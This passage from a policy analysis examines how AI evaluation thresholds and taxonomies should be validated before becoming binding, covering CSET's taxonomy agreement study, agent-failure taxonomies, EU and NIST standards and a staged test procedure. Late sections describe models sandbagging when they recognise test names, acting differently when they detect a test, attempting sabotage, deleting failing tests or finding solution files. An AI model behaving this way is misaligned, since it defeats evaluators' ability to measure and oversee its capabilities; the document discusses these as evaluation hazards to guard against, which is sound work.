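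5. **The effect of a cap on alignment.** Researchers could bring models to the same capability by two routes, a strong pretrained model with little reinforcement learning and a weaker one with a lot, and then compare how they behave and how easy they are to monitor.

Companies could assemble much of the first two from models they already have. The last requires new training runs and could take longer than OpenAI needs to reach 0.70 at its recent pace. Adopting a limit before then would mean not knowing whether it made the next models safer or just moved their training to a stage that is harder to control.

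## Whether people can apply a taxonomy consistently, and what it leaves out

Some rules depend on a class instead of a number. The FDA's model-risk ratings work this way, and a contract could require more human supervision for agents in a "high autonomy" class. Assessors who disagree about a score can rerun the test, but if they disagree about a class, they have to work out whether the problem is the definition, the evidence or one of the assessors.

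A taxonomy should face six tests before anyone relies on it for such a decision:

| Test | How to run it | What would count against the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between users | Give the same cases and evidence to people who didn't write the taxonomy | They choose different classes |
| Agreement with experts | Compare users' answers with those of specialists | Users settle on an answer that specialists reject |
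| Coverage | Collect real cases first, then classify them | Many cases fit no class, or only a catch-all |
| Overlap | Record which classes users confuse or always choose together | Users can't tell two classes apart |
| Usefulness | See whether knowing the class improves decisions | Cases in different classes need the same response |
| Stability | Freeze the definitions and apply them to newer systems | The definitions need rewriting |

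Passing one test is weak evidence that a taxonomy will pass the others. A taxonomy with a single class called "AI system" would get perfect agreement and full coverage, but it wouldn't help anyone make decisions.

### CSET's experiment

In late 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the two agreement tests on four draft taxonomies of AI systems. It had developed the taxonomies with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people completed 1,831 classifications. Each person read one taxonomy and short descriptions of three to five systems, such as a missile defence system or a credit-scoring tool, and chose a level for each property.

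Frameworks A, B and C covered only autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they described autonomy. A used high, medium, low and none, and B used significant, some and minimal. C used action, decision and perception, according to how far a system gets before a person has to step in. Framework D, an early version of the OECD's taxonomy, had nine properties, including the industry and the structure of the data.

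CSET called a classification consistent if at least 65% of users chose the same level. Framework C was the most consistent of the three short frameworks, but only 7 of its 16 classifications (44%) met that threshold. Users classified impact consistently for five of the eight systems and autonomy for two. With Framework D, 51% of classifications across all nine properties were consistent, but only 43% of those for autonomy and impact were.

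With Framework D, users agreed about the autonomy of only one system, Caster, which predicts harmful drug interactions for scientists to evaluate. Of the users, 76% rated its autonomy as medium, while the experts had rated it as low. A test of agreement alone would have counted this as a success. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too. Usually three to five of them classified each system, and CSET combined their answers into one when they differed. Aiken therefore treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency.

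The clearest practical lesson is that a rubric, a one-page table summarising the levels, helps people match the experts' answers. CSET gave it to only half of the people using Framework A. Those without it matched the experts on 43% of their answers, significantly less often than those who had it. The evidence for descriptive labels is weaker. People did better with Framework C, which used them, than with Framework A, but Framework C also had shorter definitions and no "none" level, and CSET tested it three months later on different people. Frameworks B and C are easier to compare, and their users matched the experts about equally often.

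### How much 65% agreement means

If 65% of users rate a system's autonomy as medium and the rest split evenly between high and low, two users picked at random would agree only 48% of the time (0.65² + 2 × 0.175²). A classification can therefore pass CSET's test even though two assessors would disagree more often than not. Agreement between pairs of users ranged from 94% for the impact of the missile defence system to 28% for the autonomy of two systems under Framework A. Guessing at random among that framework's four levels would produce 25% agreement.

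CSET chose 65% to be confident, after allowing for sampling error, that more than half of all users would agree. When it required only a simple majority, the number of systems with consistent autonomy ratings more than doubled for Frameworks B and C and tripled for D. The choice of threshold can even reverse the conclusion. In January 2021, with 114 classifications of the OECD's draft complete, CSET listed autonomy among the properties that users handled well, because a majority had matched the experts on all but two systems (notes on the OECD website, *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned*, 2021). By November, with more data and the stricter threshold, autonomy was the main weakness.

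The users were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and only 13% of them said they were very familiar with AI. Those who reported greater familiarity were no more accurate. Eleven US government officials who tried Frameworks A, B and C matched the experts on 58% of answers, compared with 52% for the crowd workers. The officials too were more consistent about impact than about autonomy, but eleven people are too few to show how well officials in general would do.

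The descriptions caused some of the disagreement. One system scored the quality of photographs of faces, but its description didn't name an industry, so users placed it in several. An assessor with full documentation and more time than the users' average of eleven minutes would probably do better. But a company's own assessor might also prefer whichever class carries fewer obligations, an incentive that users in the experiment didn't have. The experiment also covered so few systems that one more consistent classification under Framework C would have raised its result by six percentage points, however many people took part.

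### What the OECD kept

In its January notes, CSET warned the OECD about low agreement, and also that people assigned to the OECD's framework were much more likely to give up than those assigned to a shorter one. Some classes also overlapped. A self-driving public shuttle could belong to transport, public administration or recreation, and CSET couldn't separate two types of machine learning from the question about data structure.

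The OECD then invited the public to try the framework on seven example systems. It received more than 850 survey responses, but only 151 people finished classifying one of the examples. The consultation draft (OECD, 2021) had four main dimensions. The final *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022), published the following February, added a fifth, "People & Planet", for effects on users, rights and the environment. CSET had suggested asking whether a system's decisions can be reversed, and the final version includes a similar question about whether users can opt out of a system or challenge its output.

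The OECD reworded several questions after the survey. It didn't drop criteria that produced inconsistent answers, but marked them for use only "where objective and consistent information is available". The survey results don't match those marks very well:

| Criterion | Average consistency | Blank or uncertain answers | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative or discriminative model | 80% | 31% | Yes |
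| Technical maturity | 68% | 7% | Yes |
| Type of AI model | 59% | 15% | No |
| Level of autonomy | 56% | 10% | No |
| How the model was built | 56% | 27% | No |
| Quality of the data | 52% | 17% | Yes |

The OECD also wanted to keep criteria that are essential to useful results, and there is a strong case that autonomy is one. Keeping it does little harm in a voluntary tool for describing AI systems, but a legislature that copied the framework into law would be relying on one of the properties that people classified least consistently.

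The final version has four levels of autonomy: a person takes all the actions, the system acts if a person agrees, the system acts unless a person vetoes it, or the system acts without human involvement. These levels are more concrete than "medium" and "high", but an AI agent that asks permission before deleting files but not before editing them could belong to two of them. The user can also change these permission settings in a few seconds.

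General-purpose models are even harder to classify. The OECD says its framework suits specific applications better than generic systems, and it classified GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only as a tool for creative writing. In that role GPT-3 had low autonomy and "narrow deployment". ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3, came out nine months after that classification and soon had many millions of users. So each classification would have to apply to a particular use of a model, and someone would have to review it when that use changed.

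### Testing agent-failure taxonomies on fresh cases

Researchers often report agreement measured while they were still writing the definitions. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled the work of AI research agents, discussed their differences and revised the taxonomy, reaching a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. That shows the experts came to share an understanding of the categories, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them much less.

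For a harder test, described in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a taxonomy of 65 types of failure from 397 cases in research papers and 1,196 on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The taxonomy also records the stage of the work, the ability involved, and whether the agent, something outside it or both were responsible. Agreement in a pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they clarified the rules. A second annotator then practised on separate cases and labelled 230 more without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

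That level of agreement is respectable for such a detailed scheme, but the remaining disagreements could matter in a dispute. On the GitHub cases, kappa was 0.71 for judgments of who or what was responsible. Given how often each answer occurred, the annotators probably disagreed on this in roughly one case in seven. The 230 cases were new to the second annotator, but they came from the collection that had shaped the taxonomy.

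To test the taxonomy's coverage and stability on held-out cases, Li and colleagues froze the definitions and then collected 69 failures from papers that appeared between July 2025 and September 2026. But research papers describe different problems from those that programmers report. In the original collection, failures of external tools made up 26% of the GitHub cases and 3% of those from papers. The 69 cases therefore provide little evidence of how well the taxonomy covers the faults that programmers meet most often. *AgentRx* (2026) addresses a different weakness by applying frozen definitions to a kind of task that wasn't used to write them.

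The strongest argument for the taxonomy is that it separates failures that look the same but need different repairs. When an agent's call to an outside service fails, the developer should fix the agent if it invented a setting, but changing the agent's reasoning won't help if the service was down. Nobody has yet measured whether engineers who use the taxonomy repair agents faster or more reliably.

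Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, tested their taxonomy's coverage with incidents that had harmed people. They used 695 incidents from two public databases to derive 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents, such as users being unable to see what an agent is doing. They then checked 280 records their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing classes. Even so, up to 12% of such incidents might not fit, at 95% confidence. The researchers also judged the fit themselves, using broad classes and allowing several per incident.

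Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of breakdown. They had written the definitions themselves, over more than sixteen rounds, starting from a random sample of 200 incidents. If they drew the 139 at random from all 695 incidents, about 40 of the 139 were probably in that earlier sample.

Their kappa for autonomy was 0.95, much better than CSET's results. They used only two levels, based on whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and they read the news reports behind each incident. CSET's users had three or four levels and a paragraph of description. Both differences probably helped, as did having written the definitions themselves. Giving outsiders the two-level version would show how much of the improvement came from the simpler question.

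An overall agreement score can hide a class that people apply inconsistently. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently classified 536 failures of multi-agent AI systems. Their agreement on the exact set of classes was 0.574, but only 0.374 on whether an agent had repeated itself or stalled. The researchers then wrote a more explicit rule for that class. Reporting agreement for each class makes such revisions possible, though researchers then have to test the new rule on new cases.

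People can also disagree about whether a taxonomy covers a case at all. Li and colleagues compared their taxonomy with MAST, an earlier 14-class taxonomy. They estimated that 33 of 50 cases had no place in MAST when they matched classes between the two schemes, and 39 when they read each case individually. The two methods agreed on 36 cases, for a kappa of only about 0.32. A claim that a taxonomy "covers 90% of cases" therefore needs its own reliability check.

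People who have seen a list of classes may also force cases into it. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed runs before seeing the classes. The researchers then matched these descriptions to the taxonomy to see how many it covered.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions leave out

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to these 22 classes. Caban's figures on hallucination come from this analysis.

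Five classes received no questions: the three capabilities linked to losing control of AI (evading oversight, self-replication and AI research) and the two propensities to collude with other AI systems and to come into conflict with them. There were 5 questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on cyberattacks.

The result is convincing for those six benchmarks, because they consist of questions with set answers, and a model's answers can hardly show that it would hide its actions from a supervisor. But the result doesn't show that developers never test for these abilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, a biology test that their own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests, and conclude only that public benchmarks aren't enough by themselves to show compliance.

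The total also appears inflated. More than half of it comes from MMLU, which the study counts as 115,700 questions. That matches the size of MMLU's full download, which includes 99,842 training questions that aren't part of the test.

The AI judge may be unreliable too. It agreed well with experts on 597 questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But the 597 probably included no questions on the rarest classes, so the check is almost no evidence of whether the judge would recognise one. It may also have found risks where there were none. It classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways", the same number as testing hallucination, and 1,855 as testing reliability. It seems to have put largely the same questions in all three classes.

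That pattern suggests a problem with the taxonomy as well as the judge. A wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination, as unreliable performance or simply as ignorance, and the Code's short descriptions don't clearly separate these categories. A developer could report thousands of such questions as evidence on two or three propensities.

The Code also doesn't specify how its capabilities and propensities combine into its four systemic risks (harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control), so Prandi and colleagues had to map them themselves. In their mapping, 88.2% of the questions are relevant to harmful manipulation, but most of these concern hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

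An empty class is evidence of a gap in the benchmarks rather than a fault in the taxonomy, since a danger may be listed because nobody tests for it yet. The study also can't reveal dangers the Code leaves out, because the judge could only choose among the 22 classes. To find those dangers, researchers could ask people to describe a sample of serious AI incidents in their own words, then check which descriptions fit none of the classes. Many everyday incidents wouldn't need a class, because the Code is about severe risks to the public, but a serious incident that fits none would be a reason to add one.

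### Why psychiatrists kept diagnoses with low agreement

Psychiatrists have faced the question of how much agreement is enough. Before publishing DSM-5, its 2013 manual of mental disorders, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that the second clinician confirmed only about half of the first one's diagnoses.

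DSM-5 includes both depression and generalised anxiety disorder. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues had defended a modest standard beforehand in *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?* (2012), arguing that psychiatry should expect about as much agreement as other branches of medicine get from clinical judgement. They considered a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 realistic and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. They pointed out that earlier trials had often used selected patients and specially trained interviewers, which raises agreement above what ordinary clinics achieve.

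Other reasons were specific to depression. Its symptoms overlap with those of anxiety and other disorders, and many patients have more than one disorder, so clinicians can notice the same problems but diagnose them differently. The criteria had also barely changed from the previous edition. Removing the diagnosis would have left doctors without a name for a common and treatable condition. Agreement still mattered, since a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of about zero and didn't become an official disorder.

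Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on the 1980 edition, was among the critics of the lower standard. The report of the results described the range that Kraemer and colleagues had called acceptable as "questionable", which suggests that even the trials' organisers weren't fully comfortable with it.

The defenders' comparison with ordinary practice is a good reason to test AI taxonomies on typical assessors with typical documents, even if the results look worse. Their argument for keeping depression as a diagnosis also applies to autonomy, since regulators can't sensibly ignore it just because people classify it inconsistently. But a doctor can change a diagnosis at the next appointment if the treatment isn't working. A company whose product is put in the wrong legal class may have to live with the mistake for years, and so may the public if the class is too lenient. The case for tolerating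 low agreement is therefore much weaker where one assessor's choice is final.

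## What should be shown before guidance becomes a requirement, and after

A recommendation about AI testing can become binding in several ways. A legislature can copy it into a law, a customer can write it into a contract, or a regulator can use it to interpret a vague legal phrase such as "reflecting the state of the art". A standards body can also turn it into a standard, which companies follow because doing so makes it easier to show that they comply with the law. The public routes usually involve consultation or a vote, but none of those now used for AI evaluation requires experimental evidence that the recommendation works.

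### Drafts for comment in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, publishes drafts and asks for comments. In January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls the practices "preliminary" and adoption voluntary, and allowed 60 days for comments. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to write down what they are trying to measure and to report the uncertainty in their scores. It also warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers.

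NIST asked commenters which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. That is a good question to ask before making the practices compulsory, but NIST doesn't plan to publish the replies, so outsiders can't easily check what evidence it received. Some commenters publish their own replies, such as Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered research findings on how reliable AI agents are.

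NIST released two more drafts in November. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, which covers uplift. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a label NIST now uses for its AI work.) The other draft is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2026), which NIST intends to inform other standards. It draws on a literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research, and comments are due by 18 December.

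Comments on the taxonomy will probably reveal missing attacks and confusing definitions, but not whether two security teams would put the same attack in the same class. NIST could test this by giving the definitions and descriptions of 30 attacks to people who had no part in writing them, as CSET did with its drafts. CSET's users needed about eleven minutes each, so a similar trial could fit into a comment period.

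NIST has a separate route to formal standards, which it calls "zero drafts". It publishes an outline, takes comments and writes a full draft. According to BABL AI's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Outline for AI Testing*, it then plans to submit the text to a standards body led by the private sector. AI testing is one of the first two topics.

### A rule of thumb from ten institutes

In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It doesn't cover interpreting the results, uplift studies, or most questions specific to AI agents. Because deciding what a score of 60% means requires interpretation, the document can't justify any particular threshold.

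Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance out of a model. If they then use the same questions they tuned on for the final score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES recommends dividing the test into three parts: two to five items for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final score. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of items usually matters more.

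The advice on splitting test items is sensible as long as evaluators can depart from it. If a contract ignored the footnote and required a 75/25 split, a test of 200 items would leave only 50 for the final score. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, that score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. On a test of 10,000 items, the evaluator would have to use 7,500 for tuning when a few hundred might be enough.

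They may find that harder than the footnote suggests. NAAIMES notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its conclusion about what it tested), external validity (the conclusion holds outside the test) and reproducibility. An official deciding whether a company's evaluation meets these criteria will probably look for an authoritative document, and one from ten public institutes is an obvious choice. The percentages could then become a requirement in practice without anyone deciding that they should.

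### European standards and the 2026 postponement

Companies don't have to follow the EU's harmonised standards. But once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, it presumes that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof from companies to public authorities, so companies have a strong reason to follow the standard.

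Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a committee of experts. Each draft goes through a public consultation and vote, called the Enquiry, and normally a second vote. After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, but this is not an experimental test of the standard. A standard could match the AI Act's wording on accuracy and still recommend a metric that fails to predict which systems make harmful mistakes.

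The standards are late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows the deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026, the month the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. Even then, it projected delivery for the second half of 2026. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the second vote if the Enquiry was positive, in which case the committee deals with comments from that consultation in the next version. A fault reported during the consultation could therefore remain in the version that companies use to show compliance.

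In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first delay is 16 months. The second is only 12, because the duties for AI built into products weren't due to begin until August 2027.

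Late standards were one of the main stated reasons for the postponement. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents it as a way to have standards and support ready. Niestadt (2026), in the parliamentary briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI*, also mentions delays in naming national authorities, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* adds the frameworks for assessing conformity. It's impossible to know whether late standards alone would have caused the delay.

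Under the Commission's original proposal, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, or on fixed final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 if those came sooner. Parliament and the Council rejected this trigger and kept only the final dates, so finishing the standards early will no longer bring the duties forward. Even the rejected trigger would not have required evidence that following the standards makes AI systems safer.

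### What chemical regulators ask for

Chemical regulators have formal rules for validating a new safety test before governments rely on it, a step that AI governance lacks. The OECD's Guidance Document 34, published in 2005, describes this process, which establishes that the test is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose.

The developers of a test have to explain its scientific basis and how its result relates to the harm in question. They write a detailed protocol, and several laboratories follow it to test the same chemicals, ideally labeled with code numbers so that nobody knows which is which. The developers then compare the results with what is already known about those chemicals and make the data available for independent review.

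They also need a prediction model, which is a rule that converts the laboratory result into a prediction about harm. For example, one OECD test for skin irritation applies a chemical to laboratory-grown human skin tissue. If the tissue's viability falls to 50% or less of that of untreated tissue, the chemical counts as an irritant. Because the rule is explicit, anyone can count how often it gives the wrong answer.

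| Chemical testing | Equivalent for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A defined purpose | Name the models and the decision that the score will inform | Yes |
| Trials across laboratories | Several institutes run the same test on the same model | Yes, and copying software is easier than copying a laboratory |
| A stated prediction rule | Fix in advance which scores count as dangerous | Yes |
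| Coded samples | Use unpublished questions and hide the model's name from graders | Partly, since the model may recognise a test |
| Reference chemicals with known effects | Use models whose dangerous abilities are known from realistic trials | With difficulty, because there are few such models |
| Results that last | Reuse an old validation for new models | No |

The last row shows the biggest difference. A chemical will have the same properties in ten years, and new chemicals usually arrive slowly enough for regulators to spend years on a validation study. Developers could replace every model in a similar study of an AI test before the study ended. An AI validation therefore has to be quicker and narrower, and it needs an end date.

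### Guidelines for randomised trials

The nearest AI equivalent to the chemical rules is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026. It gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, watch for people in the control group who secretly use AI, and specify which people and tasks the result applies to. The paper calls the guidelines a "structured starting point". Institutions could later make some of them compulsory, such as registering a study in advance.

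Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research on AI, and their designers want pilots and expert review before anyone uses them for policy decisions. But some of the practices have support from other fields. Journals that require researchers to share data publish more reproducible results. Even in fields that require shared data and code, about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, which outsiders could find only because they had the code. When social scientists repeat a study with new data, the effect is typically less than half the original size, which is a good reason not to base a binding rule on one trial.

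It is less clear how institutions could adopt only part of the list. The guidelines say that institutions can choose which items to make compulsory, but also that the items depend too heavily on each other for a partial version to work well. For instance, registration offers weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't have to disclose all their outcomes, so institutions should probably introduce those two requirements together.

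One guideline would be risky as a general requirement. It recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That makes sense for a claim that AI improves medical diagnosis, but in a trial of whether AI helps with biological weapons, a false negative is more dangerous. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given uplift at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants. If companies were required to act only when uplift was "significant", the stricter level would cause them to miss dangerous models more often. The guidelines also recommend reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, which would be a safer basis for such a rule.

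### A staged procedure

No government or standards body uses the following procedure as a whole. It is a synthesis of the chemical rules, the trial guidelines and the evidence on AI tests:

1. **State the hypothesis.** Say which models and which decision the threshold is for, what it identifies, how many errors are acceptable, and what result would refute it.
2. **Register the analysis.** Before collecting data, deposit the test protocol, the grading rules and the planned calculations with an independent body.
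3. **Pilot it without penalties.** Companies apply the threshold and report what happened, but a result on the wrong side has no consequences.
4. **Replicate it independently.** Evaluators who don't work for the companies or for the people who proposed the threshold try it on held-out models and tasks.
5. **Publish the results.** Release the error rates and the result for every item, with restricted access to anything dangerous.
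6. **Adopt it with an expiry or review date.** Say who will check it, what data they will need, and what happens if they don't finish in time.

Public comment is most useful at the first stage and again before adoption. Commenters can point out ambiguous terms, overlooked users and unreasonable costs, and argue about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Comments cannot supply error rates, which come from the stages in between.

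A taxonomy would go through the same stages, but testers would measure agreement between independent users and coverage of new cases instead of error rates. The amount of testing should also depend on the obligation. A few quick checks may be enough for a registration rule, but a rule that blocks a release needs all six stages.

### From proposal to rule: a cyber threshold

In the example below, the simulated 32-step network attack and the budget of 100 million tokens per run come from the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. The rest is invented.

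The regulator proposes to flag any model that completes the attack in at least two of 30 runs. Its hypothesis is that a flag indicates the model can break into a realistic, actively defended network without human help. The regulator will accept missing 10% of the models that can do this and flagging 20% of those that can't.

Requiring two successes makes the rule less sensitive to one lucky run. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in 30 runs, but only a 4% chance of two or more. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would still have a 99% chance of being flagged.

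The registered plan sets aside 20 models, including some from families that won't take part in the pilot. The threshold is rejected if the rule misses two or more dangerous models or flags four or more harmless ones. The plan also defines in advance what counts as a run, so that nobody can discard failures as technical faults afterwards.

In the pilot, developers run the test for three months. One restarts the agent whenever the software crashes, while another counts a crash as a failed attack, so the regulator rewrites that part of the protocol. The regulator also pays a team to find ways to cheat. The team trains a capable model to give up whenever it sees the computer names used in the simulation, so it scores zero. The regulator then generates new names and network layouts for each run.

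In the replication stage, two institutes in different countries separately test the 20 models on a network that the developers haven't seen. Meanwhile, a third team, which doesn't know the models' scores, tests them on a realistic copy of a defended company network. It finds that eight can break in and 12 can't. The rule missed one of the eight and wrongly flagged three of the 12.

The threshold passes the test, but the evidence for it is weak. If the rule's true miss rate were 30%, a test with eight dangerous models would reject it only about three times in four. Even if the rule caught all eight, its true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

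The regulator publishes the outcome of every run, the step at which each attack failed, and the full results for the one missed model. Vetted researchers can see the attack code. They may find that the missed model failed because of a problem with the simulation, which would be a reason to repair the simulation.

*Adoption.* The regulator requires developers of flagged models to verify the identity of users who ask for help with security work. It decides that the evidence doesn't justify blocking a release. The rule expires after 18 months unless the regulator renews it using results from new models.

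Thirty runs of 100 million tokens each come to 3 billion tokens per model, or 60 billion for all 20. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, one institute's runs would cost $60,000. The realistic exercise would probably cost far more, because it needs skilled defenders, a network to defend and people to check what the models did.

### Adopting an untested threshold in an emergency

Sometimes serious harm could happen before anyone completes these stages. The perplexity proposal might be such a case, since OpenAI's models could enter the range that worries Pachocki within months. A government could then reasonably adopt a threshold without testing it, provided it could explain why the danger was plausible, severe and too urgent for the ordinary procedure. It should also accept several duties:

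- It should state publicly that the threshold is untested and give the reasons for the chosen value.
- It should begin with obligations that it can reverse, such as giving evaluators early access or delaying a release for a few weeks.
- It should start collecting the data for a proper test on the first day, and pay for independent evaluators if necessary.
- It should let companies contest a result and let outsiders report dangerous models that the threshold missed.
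- It should set a short expiry date, perhaps nine months away, and publish results before any renewal.

If the rule lapses on its expiry date, companies can escape it by withholding the data the regulator needs, but if it renews automatically, the emergency measure can become permanent without a test. A compromise would be to let the strict obligations lapse but keep registration and reporting in place. A company that had refused to supply data would remain under the strict obligations until it did.

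Reversible measures will not always be enough. A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has released them for anyone to download. A temporary ban on releasing weights may therefore be justified on weaker evidence than a ban on offering a model through a company's own servers, where the company can switch off access later. The ban still needs an expiry date, because a false positive deprives researchers and small companies of a useful model.

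### How binding rules change the scores

A test that works well in a pilot may stop working because it becomes a requirement. A company gains little by staying just below a danger threshold during the pilot, but after adoption, doing so might help it avoid a costly delay. The scores then have to track danger even among companies that are trying to avoid being flagged, and the pilot could test this only by paying people to cheat.

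Regulators can check whether many models score just below the threshold and few score just above it. That pattern may mean companies are adjusting their models or their testing to stay under the threshold. A developer might have lowered its model's score legitimately, by removing a dangerous ability. To tell the difference, evaluators could test the model on unpublished tasks that require the same ability. If it does poorly only on the official test, the company has probably lowered the score without reducing the danger.

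Unpublished tasks also help with contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme, which it calls a "sequestered testbed", to evaluate models on data their developers haven't seen. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing questions and responses, because a total score can hide faulty questions and contamination.

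An evaluator could keep its current questions private and still let people check its work by replacing, say, a quarter of the questions each year and publishing the retired ones with every model's answers. People would find some mistakes too late to correct an old decision, but in time for the next one. Questions about weapons or working cyberattacks would still need restricted access. Canada's AI safety institute argues for such "selective disclosure", according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

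Models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A model might avoid a harmful action because the company in the scenario has an obviously invented name, but take that action for a real customer. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report when a model says it may be in a test, and warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so. A rule that counted only such statements would reward developers for training models to stop making them.

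A better check is to run several versions of a task, some realistic and some obviously artificial. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 1% of the artificial versions and 9% of the realistic ones. The average is hardly useful, since real work will look more like the realistic versions. A binding rule needs an "inconclusive" verdict for cases like this, with consequences such as closer monitoring until better tests are available. Otherwise a company could treat every doubtful result as a pass.

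Models sometimes raise their scores on a test without having the ability it measures. NAAIMES gives examples of models that search for answers online, delete failing software tests or find solution files left in the test environment. It recommends isolating the model, reading transcripts, and scanning for cheating at scale with another AI model that has first been checked against human judgements. Such cheating produces false alarms on a test for dangerous abilities, and it could put patients at risk on a test that a company has to pass before selling a medical tool.

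Even if no one games a test, it stops being informative once almost every model gets a similar score, which evaluators call saturation. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output, could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but it remained in wide use after 2024. If nearly all new models pass a required safety test, the models may have become safer, or the test may have become too easy. A regulator could require a review whenever more than 90% of a year's new models fall on the same side of a threshold. The 90% figure would also be a convention, but setting it wrong would only make the review early or late.

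Legal deadlines change behaviour too. Under the EU's postponement, a company that places a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off improvements. Monitoring should therefore include exempt systems.

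### The review clauses in Europe and California

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when necessary in light of technological developments, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware. The Commission can do this without a new law, which directly addresses the drift in compute thresholds. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. A wider evaluation is due by August 2029 and every four years after that.

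California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", which contains the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The department has to consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The legislature would still have to change the law for an update to take effect, and it can ignore the advice. The law also requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year.

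Unlike most proposals that aren't yet binding, both laws recognise that their thresholds will go out of date. But neither law makes its threshold expire or requires a count of the dangerous models the threshold missed or the harmless ones it caught. The Commission could therefore lower its threshold because algorithms had improved without knowing whether the old or the new value identified the right models.

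The first Californian recommendations would be a good occasion to start comparing training compute with dangerous-capability results, using the models released in 2026. The comparison would give legislators more evidence than a general statement that technology has advanced, though it wouldn't establish the right threshold.

### Cost, delay and capture

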